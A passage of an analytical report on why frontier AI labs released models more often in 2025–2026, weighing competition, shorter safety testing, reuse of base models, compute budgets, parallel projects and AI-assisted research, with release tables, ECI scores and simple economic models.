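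Investors may add to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and private investors valued each at nearly $1 trillion. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. 钛媒体 suggests that OpenAI wanted to undercut its rival in front of investors and to show that its costs were improving after an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. This reading fits OpenAI's advertised cost of $2.89 per task, about 5% of the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

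OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back because it missed two safety thresholds, as 虎嗅网's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026) reported. OpenAI retrained the model and released it as GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers got it later than planned. OpenAI may still have picked the release date with Anthropic in mind, but the rivalry did not bring this release forward.

### The launches of September 2026

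The busiest week for releases so far began on Tuesday, 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On Wednesday Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Thursday OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a university in Abu Dhabi published K2 Horizon, a family of open models.

CNBC interviewed Altman that Thursday. According to IT之家, he said all the companies were iterating faster and that the recent burst was partly due to everyone coming back from their summer holidays.

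The holiday explanation fits the preceding months fairly well. On 27 August, 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) described a lull in which neither company had advanced the frontier for nearly two months, while concern about safety grew. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in early June, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 about a month later. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, so the lull applied only to the companies' most capable models. The September launches came about twelve weeks after the previous such model at Anthropic and two months after it at OpenAI. Those intervals were ordinary by the standards of 2025, and they drew attention because they ended in the same week.

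OpenAI also could not have built its model in response to the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of research and bold decisions about pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. At most, Anthropic's launch on Tuesday could have influenced which day OpenAI chose for its release.

Later in the month, OpenAI and Anthropic also competed on price. On 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other, and *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) treated the releases as part of a price war. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost half as much as their predecessors, according to 新智元, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5. Anthropic followed with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a week after GPT-6 Sol.

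*Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes these as mid-tier and cost-reduced models, sold mainly on price and how they handled risky requests. Opus 5.5, for instance, matched Fable 5.1 on most work. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra on the main agent tests at a fifth of the price. Customers benefited from both models, but neither had to be more capable than the best model already on sale.

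OpenAI also concentrated its launches around its marketing calendar. 新智元 reports that before the company's developer conference on 29 September, Altman said he couldn't remember OpenAI ever having so much to release while preparing for an event.

### Why an early launch shortens only one interval

Releasing a finished model earlier shortens the interval before it and lengthens the interval after it by the same number of days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, at intervals of 29 and 56 days. If OpenAI had waited until 31 December to release GPT-5.2, the intervals would have been 49 and 36 days, with the same average of 42.5 days.

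Cutting tests can have a more lasting effect, depending on when work on the next model starts. Imagine a company that needs 90 days to develop each model and 60 to test it, and then cuts testing to 15 days:

| When development of the next model starts | Interval before the cut | First interval after | Later intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the previous model's launch | 150 days | 105 days | 105 days |
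| As soon as the previous model is ready for testing | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |

In the first row, testing delays the next project, so the cut shortens every interval. In the second row, the company develops one model while it tests another, so the cut brings all later launches forward by 45 days but shortens only the first interval.

OpenAI in late 2025 resembled the second row. It had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and released it less than one month after GPT-5.1, so the two projects must have overlapped. If each project takes D days from start to launch and a company always has N in progress, its average release interval is D/N. OpenAI's average interval in 2025 was 52 days on Segreto's count, so if each project took 180 days, that would imply three or four in progress at once. A company can therefore shorten its intervals permanently by finishing each project faster or, if it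 has the staff and chips, by running more projects at once.

Cuts in testing can explain only part of the shortening in OpenAI's release intervals. Its tests went from about six months for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about a week for some testers of o3 in April 2025. If this saved the full six months and projects overlapped throughout, OpenAI fitted into 25 months a series of releases that would otherwise have taken 31, which made its average interval about 19% shorter. But its average interval fell by 35% between 2024 and 2025 alone, even with GPT-4 Turbo included in the 2024 count. By April 2025 there was also very little testing time left to cut, so shorter testing could not have produced further acceleration in 2026.

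The estimate would be too low if OpenAI's projects had waited for one another in 2023 and 2024. Testing uses some of the same specialists and chips as development, so the true figure is probably between those in the two rows of the table.

### When small releases pay

Competition can also keep intervals short by making smaller improvements worth releasing. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, offers a theory of how a company chooses between small and large updates. He starts from the observation that AI companies tend to go long periods without a release, issue a burst of minor updates, and occasionally switch to a new base model or architecture.

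In the model, one company privately observes a number z, which represents the technical condition and reputation of its product. It moves partly by steady drift and partly at random:

dz = μ(z) dt + φ(z) dW.

The first term is the drift and the second is the random part. The company can pay K₁ for a patch, a cheap update that is easy to reverse, or a larger sum K₂ for a pivot, such as a new base model. Each resets z to its own target level. Buhai proves that, under his assumptions, the best policy is to issue a patch when z falls to a lower level β₁, make a pivot when z rises to an upper level β₂, and otherwise wait. Responding to every small movement would waste money because each change has a fixed cost.

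The public can't see z, so it estimates z from noisy test results, and the company decides how often to publish them. A buyer adopts the product once the public's estimate is high enough. Near a decision, the company stops publishing for a while so that a stray result can't upset the estimate.

Buhai derives three predictions that researchers could check against companies' release notes and evaluation reports. The first is that companies will publish fewer and more uniform results just before a major release, then a burst of them at launch. The second is that published performance will settle at two levels, one after patches and another after pivots. The third is that a company's debts will affect when it pivots but not when it makes easily reversible patches.

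He proposes ways to measure these things but does not report measurements. OpenAI's handling of o3 fits the first prediction poorly, since the company published striking results four months before the release. The model also assumes that the public can see when a company has suspended publication, but real companies seldom announce this. Because the model includes only one company and no rival launches, it doesn't directly show how one developer's release changes another's timing.

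A simpler calculation, of a kind economists have long used for stock control, brings competition in. Suppose the best rival product pulls ahead by v points a day, each point of disadvantage costs the company h dollars a day in lost sales, and each release costs K dollars and closes the gap. If the company releases every τ days, it is behind by vτ/2 points on average, and its daily cost is

K/τ + hvτ/2.

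The first part falls as releases become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

τ = √(2K/(hv)).

If customers become four times as ready to leave, h quadruples and the best interval halves, for example from 100 days to 50. Each release then has to close a gap only half as large. Unlike bringing one launch forward, this keeps the interval shorter for as long as the pressure lasts, even if the technology advances no faster.

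The cost of a release, K, includes testing. If every release needed six months of specialist work, few companies would release minor updates, but a company that automates its tests or reuses earlier results can release them often. Halving K shortens the best interval between releases by 29%. Cuts in testing can have a lasting effect even when projects overlap, because they change which improvements are worth releasing on their own.

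The releases of autumn 2026 look like this kind of competition. Two versions of GPT-6 Sol came out a week apart. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in late September, Carbon in October, and Hydrogen and then Neon in November, according to a writer for 钛媒体, who complains that launches have become a routine target and that users notice less and less difference between versions. But smaller steps between releases can't explain why capability has grown faster since late 2024. Dividing the same progress into more releases would not have changed the rate of growth on the ECI, which more than doubled.

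## Point releases from a shared base model, 2025 to mid-2026

GPT-5.2 reached customers 29 days after GPT-5.1. Even DeepSeek-V3's quick pretraining run took 54 days, so OpenAI can't have begun a new base model after launching GPT-5.1 and finished it in time. Either it had started much earlier or it reused a base model it already had. The same question arises for most frontier releases of this period, many of which were point releases in three series:

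| Series | Release | Date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
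| | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 25 Mar 2025 | – |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May version) | 6 May 2025 | 42 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 5 Jun 2025 | 30 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 166 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |

The date for GPT-5.1 comes from its announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025). Epoch AI uses the following day, which is the date in the model's version name. With that date, the gaps before and after the release are 98 and 28 days.

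Some of the unevenness comes from which models are counted. The list includes GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. If it is excluded, the interval between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is 84 days. Anthropic's 111-day gap appears because the list omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model released on 29 September 2025 that scores 2.5 points higher than Opus 4.1 on the ECI. With Sonnet 4.5 included, Anthropic's intervals are 75, 55, 56, 73, 70 and 42 days, which show no clear shortening until the last one.

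### How one base model yields several releases

A base model is a set of numbers, so a developer can train a copy and keep the original. It can train new copies of the original as often as it likes, or continue RL from the latest version, as OpenAI did with o1. It can also resume pretraining for a while on recent text, which updates the model's knowledge without the cost of starting again.

A release can also come from combining two product lines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a model that combined GPT-5.2-Codex's programming ability with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge, and ran 25% faster. OpenAI employee Romain Huet, quoted in Willison (2026), said the company had no separate programming line from GPT-5.4 onwards.

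The best-documented example of reuse is DeepSeek, which publishes its models and how it made them. It built both R1 and V3.2 by further training the base model it had pretrained for V3 in 2024, and the further training was modest. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took only 5% more training compute in total than the May 2025 version of R1. V3.2 was released 340 days after V3 and scores 13.5 points higher on the ECI (146.6, compared with 133.1).

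DeepSeek's next base model arrived in April 2026 with V4-Pro, which had 1.6 trillion parameters to V3's 671 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.3 times as much training compute as V3.2, but it scores only 3.1 points higher. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes V4-Pro's main technical advances as improvements in handling very long texts, so the score comparison slightly understates its progress. Even so, a developer could have achieved most of the progress of these 16 months without pretraining a new base model.

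### Which releases shared a base model

American developers rarely say which of their models share a base, so outsiders have to work from clues. One is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. OpenAI publishes it, along with prices, in its documentation for software developers:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Days from cutoff to release | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
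|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 Sep 2024 | 311 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30 Sep 2024 | 408 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 Aug 2025 | 102 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 Aug 2025 | 158 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 Aug 2025 | 186 | $2.50 / $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 Dec 2025 | 143 | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 Apr 2026 | 126 | $10 / $50 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5* and *GPT-5.1* list the same knowledge cutoff date, so the two models almost certainly share a base. OpenAI could have pretrained a second base model on text ending on the same day, but it would have had little reason to leave out more than a year of newer material.

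It is hard to tell whether GPT-5.2 has a new base model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists a cutoff eleven months later than GPT-5.1's and a price 40% higher, as one would expect from a new, larger base model. But resuming pretraining on an old base would also move the cutoff. If OpenAI had started from scratch after 31 August 2025, it would have had 102 days for pretraining, post-training, safety tests and several weeks of customer trials, which is possible but very tight. OpenAI more likely added the newest text late, either to a pretraining run already under way or to a base model it had finished long before, but nobody outside the company knows which.

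GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 have the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-5.2, so they probably share its base model. GPT-5.4's higher price came with a context window more than twice as large, so the price isn't good evidence of a bigger model.

Prices are generally weak evidence of whether a release uses a new base model, because developers change them for commercial reasons. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), the update log of a software company's model tracker, records that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, then cut those prices to $4 and $20 in August without changing the model. Anthropic cut the price of Opus from $15 to $5 per million input tokens with Opus 4.5. A smaller model, cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin could explain that cut.

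Cutoffs can also mislead if they come from an unreliable list. DemandSphere listed GPT-5.5's cutoff as August 2025, the same as GPT-5.2's, until September 2026, when it checked its 18 OpenAI entries against the company's documentation and found errors in nine. Anyone relying on the old entry would have concluded that GPT-5.5 reused GPT-5.2's base model.

Of the releases in OpenAI's series, GPT-5.5 has the best evidence of new pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists a later knowledge cutoff than GPT-5.4's and double the price. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) links it to the codename Spud, which Kan and colleagues identify as OpenAI's newest pretraining run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as the first base model OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. Kan and colleagues instead call it the first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5, and add "sorry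 garlic doesn't count". Garlic was the codename of an earlier OpenAI project, so OpenAI may have pretrained a smaller model in between, possibly for GPT-5.2.

There is less evidence for Claude Opus. Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, which can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A base model learns a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so a new tokenizer is easiest to introduce at the start of pretraining, though a developer can also fit one to an existing model with enough further training. Kan and colleagues found Opus 4.7 only slightly better than 4.6 in daily use, with most of the noticeable changes in its features. Because of its new tokenizer, Opus 4.7 may use a new base model, but Anthropic hasn't said which Opus versions share one.

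Google has been more open about which releases share a base model. According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which implies new pretraining. Google also confirmed a case of reuse in 2026, when its documentation described Gemini 3.8 Flash as built on Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of a new base model, according to DemandSphere. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the fourth Flash release in under four months. The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out within 72 days under one name and very likely share a base.

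### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI moved towards repeated post-training after a disappointment with pretraining. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, made with much more pretraining, but the model scored below the smaller o1 on the ECI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which he calls "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

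Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 arithmetic operations to pretrain GPT-5, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 actually took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about one-fifteenth as many, but labels the estimate speculative. The estimated total is less than twice what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

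Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to how little developers had been spending on post-training. Before the first reasoning models, they typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining. With the new RL methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would perform about as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had little data for its estimate.

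OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, which should have produced a better model than GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Perfecting an RL method takes many trial runs, and in each one the model generates many attempts. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run, so every trial takes longer. Scaling up RL also requires new training tasks, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore post-trained a smaller model as much as it could by August 2025.

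This account is an inference from outside, but it fits the estimates for other models. xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet it scores 2.9 points lower. Epoch AI also considers whether OpenAI wanted a model that was cheap to run, but gives this explanation less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. Both motives probably contributed, and a smaller base model also makes each later round of RL quicker and cheaper.

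In September 2025, Epoch AI did not expect the arrangement to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to total training compute. Epoch AI expected that developers could not keep up this pace for much more than a year. It thought total training compute would then return to its earlier growth, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It noted that a shortage of good text or RL tasks could prevent this.

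### Larger base models return

GPT-5.5 came out seven months after that forecast and supports the direction Epoch AI predicted. OpenAI notes in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that larger models are often slower to run but that this one responds as fast as GPT-5.4, which strongly suggests that GPT-5.5 is larger. Both OpenAI and Nvidia said it was trained on a cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Kan and colleagues say that this refers to RL alone. If so, post-training had grown in a year and a half from a small addition to training into work that used some of OpenAI's newest and largest machines.

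Anthropic appears to have scaled up pretraining at the same time. Kan and colleagues identify Capybara as the codename of its newest pretraining run and report that Claude Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus. Reports in spring 2026 connected the two names. This price difference is better evidence of a larger model than the small changes within the GPT-5 series, but Anthropic has given no figure for compute.

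The forecast about GPT-6 itself is probably right, though unconfirmed. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra partly to "big bets" in pretraining, and OpenAI's *Models* lists its input price as twice GPT-5.5's. Neither fact shows how it compares with GPT-4.5, since chips improved greatly in the eighteen months between the two models.

GPT-5.5 used a new base model, but this didn't noticeably delay its release. It followed GPT-5.4 by 49 days, close to the average for the series. Its improvement was also unexceptional, at 2.4 ECI points over GPT-5.4, less than GPT-5.2 had gained over GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have released the new base model after relatively little RL, as soon as it was better than the old one, and left further improvement for later versions. That would keep the gains small and the intervals short, but OpenAI hasn't published how much RL each version received.

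### How much each release improved

A company can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller pieces. If that is the only reason the intervals shorten, halving the interval halves the average gain per release, and the gain per 100 days stays the same.

The ECI scores allow a rough test. The ranges in brackets are Epoch AI's margins of error:

| Release | ECI | Gain over previous | Gain per 100 days |
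|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.8 (147.2–156.2) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 (151.2–160.3) | 3.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 155.9 (153.8–164.1) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 (153.7–163.8) | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 (156.4–165.9) | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Opus 4 | 143.1 (140.4–148.8) | – | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 144.3 (141.7–150.5) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 149.6 (146.6–155.9) | 5.3 | 4.8 |
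| Opus 4.6 | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 146.2 (143.4–152.0) | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 (150.9–160.4) | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) | 1.6 | 1.8 |

GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro both span 259 days. OpenAI gained 8.6 points with five new models and Google gained 8.9 with two, so OpenAI released models more than twice as often but did not progress faster.

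OpenAI's own history leads to a similar conclusion. Before GPT-5, its flagship reasoning models were o1 and o3, at about 142.7 and 147.1 points:

| Period | New models | Average interval | Average gain | Gain per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 (Dec 2024 to Aug 2025) | 2 | 122 days | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 (Aug 2025 to Apr 2026) | 5 | 52 days | 1.7 | 3.3 |

If OpenAI had kept waiting for gains of 3.7 points before each release, its slightly faster progress would have shortened the average interval from 122 days to about 110. The rest of the drop, from 110 days to 52, came from releasing smaller improvements. Those were worthwhile only because each release cost less, and reusing a base model is an obvious way to lower the cost.

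Claude Opus is a less clear case. In the 186 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, Anthropic released two new versions and gained 6.5 points. In the next 185 days it released three and gained 8.7. At the earlier pace, those three releases would have averaged 2.2 points each, but they averaged 2.9, so Anthropic seems to have made faster progress as well as smaller steps. But this conclusion depends heavily on the jump to Opus 4.6. The two releases after it gained 2.7 points in 112 days, slower than the average for the series.

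Differences in testing may also explain part of that jump. In Epoch AI's main entries, Opus 4.5 could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, while Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum effort. The same problem affects the largest OpenAI gain. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.1 at "high" effort, which was that model's top setting, and GPT-5.2 at a new, higher setting called "xhigh". Customers could also use the higher setting, so the gain was real, but they paid for more tokens to get it.

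The margins of error are much too wide to rank the individual steps, since every pair of neighbouring ranges in the table overlaps. For GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, treating the two errors as independent gives a gain between −5.5 and 10.1 points. Over the whole series, the same method gives ranges entirely above zero, with gains of 0.7 to 6.3 points per 100 days for OpenAI and 2.3 to 6.3 for Anthropic. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because an error in the index tends to move all recent models in the same direction. Even so, the rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 could have been well above or below the earlier rate.

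A single index also misses much of what developers were trying to improve. GPT-5.1 gained nothing on the ECI, but OpenAI presented it mainly as warmer, more conversational and better at following instructions. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 needed significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same programming tasks. GPT-5.5 also improved unevenly, with a sizeable gain for customers who did command-line work. Its score rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests such work, but only from 57.7% to 58.6% on a set of software repairs.

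Capability had already begun to grow faster before GPT-5 came out. What changed afterwards at OpenAI was mostly how often it released its progress.

### Larger budgets and parallel projects

Another explanation is that developers bought more computing power and hired enough people to work on several models at once. Based on reported projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

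In 2024, about $500 million of the money, or 10%, went into the training runs that produced released models, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. Epoch AI counted only the final run for each model that OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. It counted trial runs made to prepare for a final run as experiments, so getting a particular model ready cost more than its share of the $500 million.

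OpenAI could have paid for more releases without reusing anything. Epoch AI noted that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.55 times a year. OpenAI's research spending grew 1.8 times in 2025, and if each dollar bought 1.35 times as much computing as a year earlier, its research compute grew about 2.4 times. With the same share of the budget, it could therefore have done roughly 1.6 times as many final runs (2.4 divided by 1.55). By comparison, its average release interval shortened by a factor of about 1.5 from 2024 to 2025.

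The close match is partly coincidence, and it doesn't show that budgets determine how often companies release models. When final runs take only a tenth of the compute, a company that wants another release usually has enough for the run. It is more likely to be waiting for improvements worth including. A larger budget helps by letting the company run more experiments at once, so it accumulates tested improvements faster. This is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5, which is that OpenAI lacked the experiments and time to post-train a larger model. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run used less.

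Comparisons between companies also suggest that compute only partly explains the shorter intervals. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, out of expected total expenses of $9.7 billion for 2025, according to reporting collected by Epoch AI. That is less than half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025, though the categories may not match exactly. Yet on Kadam's list, Anthropic released 11 models in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI released 12. xAI used far more compute for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-5, but its number of releases stayed the same from 2025 to 2026.

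OpenAI's spending in 2026 also suggests that compute was not the main limit on releases. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, yet its total number of releases on Kadam's list fell by one. Much of the new capacity serves customers or became available only later in the year, and OpenAI did release more flagships. But if compute had been the main limit, a tripling should have had a clearer effect.

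The evidence for parallel projects is stronger. GPT-5.5's training text runs to 1 December 2025, 143 days before its release, so OpenAI must have been developing it for at least part of that period. In the same 143 days, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra's training text runs to 30 April 2026, one week after GPT-5.5 came out, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while Astra was still unfinished or in testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8 in the early summer of 2026. Fable 5 cost twice as much and scored 2.7 points higher, and no company could have developed such a model in 12 days.

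Parallel work and reuse depend on each other. OpenAI could spend months preparing GPT-5.5 without making customers wait, because it could release GPT-5.2's successors in the meantime. More computing power made it easier to do both at once. GPT-5.4 came out 28 days after the previous release and 49 days before the next. The work had to overlap, since 77 days would have been very little time to develop two frontier models one after the other.

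## 2026: AI's share of the research, government review and withheld models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it described the model as its first to be instrumental in creating itself. OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and analyse test results. An early version of a model can't help with its own pretraining, so this help must have come between the end of pretraining and the launch. When a company reuses a base model, those later stages determine the release interval, so even a model that helped only with engineering chores could shorten it.

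The release intervals at OpenAI and Anthropic shrank by a third to a half from 2024 to 2025. AI could have caused this only if it was already speeding up research by then.

### How much of the research AI leads

The most direct estimate is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising.

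Anthropic had its own models rate the work, which is a serious weakness of these figures. A Claude model may give too much credit to another Claude model, and whether Claude "led" the work is a matter of judgement when a person picks the problem and Claude does the next forty steps. A consistent bias would distort each month's figure more than the increase between them, but only if Anthropic used the same rater for both months. It is hard to guess whether the company would have wanted a higher or lower number, because it was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive was calling for slower development.

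Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it sped the work up. If Claude's 26% came on top of everything people were already doing, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what it had been. If Claude took over tasks people would otherwise have done, and they did nothing useful with the time saved, output wouldn't rise at all. But the figure leaves out Claude's help with work that people led.

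Anthropic had published other indicators in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude succeeded 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all such evidence comes from companies that chose to release it.

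### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this meant for research. Kwa (2026) started with a standard formula from economics,

Y = C^β × N^(1−β),

where Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code written, N is the amount of everything else (planning, reading, discussing results) and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If N stays the same and C grows by a factor M, output grows by M^β. With β at one half and M at 8, that is √8, or 2.83.

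The formula assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, so Kwa tried others. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would cut back on coding, and they would have had to write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code easily replaces other work, they would spend almost all their time on it, and writing it 4.2 times as fast would be enough. Despite this gap, the resulting estimates are close, at 2.75 and 3.07.

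A company's research also depends on computing power, so faster researchers don't speed up the whole by the same factor. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall pace grows as researcher output to the power 0.55. The first column below has Anthropic's code figures as Kwa gives them, and the rest follow from the two formulas:

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Output per researcher | Overall pace | Overall pace if half the code is padding |
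|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The last column matters because AI tends to write long code, and people with an AI assistant write code they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa estimated a researcher speed-up of about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

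Anthropic gave a more modest assessment in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. It wrote that AI's contribution fell "well short of" doubling its overall progress and was mostly in engineering execution, with less in research judgement. Mythos Preview had scored far above Anthropic's previous models, so this implied that AI assistance wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Mythos Preview's high price suggests that the improvement came partly from a larger model, and the gain from a one-time increase in size may not repeat.

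The disagreement is partly about how much more productive staff would have to be to double overall progress. In March, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take ten times that gain, or roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about five times, and Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa applies it, gives 3.5 times. If staff really were four times as productive, and each of these relationships follows a power law, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.8 times on Redwood's and 2.1 times on the formula. The staff estimate is doubtful, though, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

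### Whether assistants already helped in 2025

METR's early-2025 trial is the best evidence that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for, and measured how long each task took. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

This weakens the claim that coding assistants were already driving faster releases that spring. It doesn't refute the claim, because the developers had little experience with the tools and some companies' staff had much more. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and found that AI was radically changing their work. Given METR's result, though, a survey can't establish how much faster anyone was working. The same problem came up in May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February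 report on the risks of automated research. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Later attempts at measurement suggest that assistants had become much more useful. METR could no longer run the same kind of trial because developers so disliked working without AI, and people in a later survey reported working about twice as fast. The survey result is again self-reported, but the developers' reluctance to give up the tools is evidence that doesn't depend on their estimates of their own speed.

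Based on the figures in the table, AI could have made Anthropic's research at most 1.3 times as fast by the last quarter of 2025, which would shorten a release interval by about 23%. AI's effect over the whole year must have been smaller. Anthropic's average interval fell by about 40% in 2025, even with the winter gaps included, so most of that drop had other causes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

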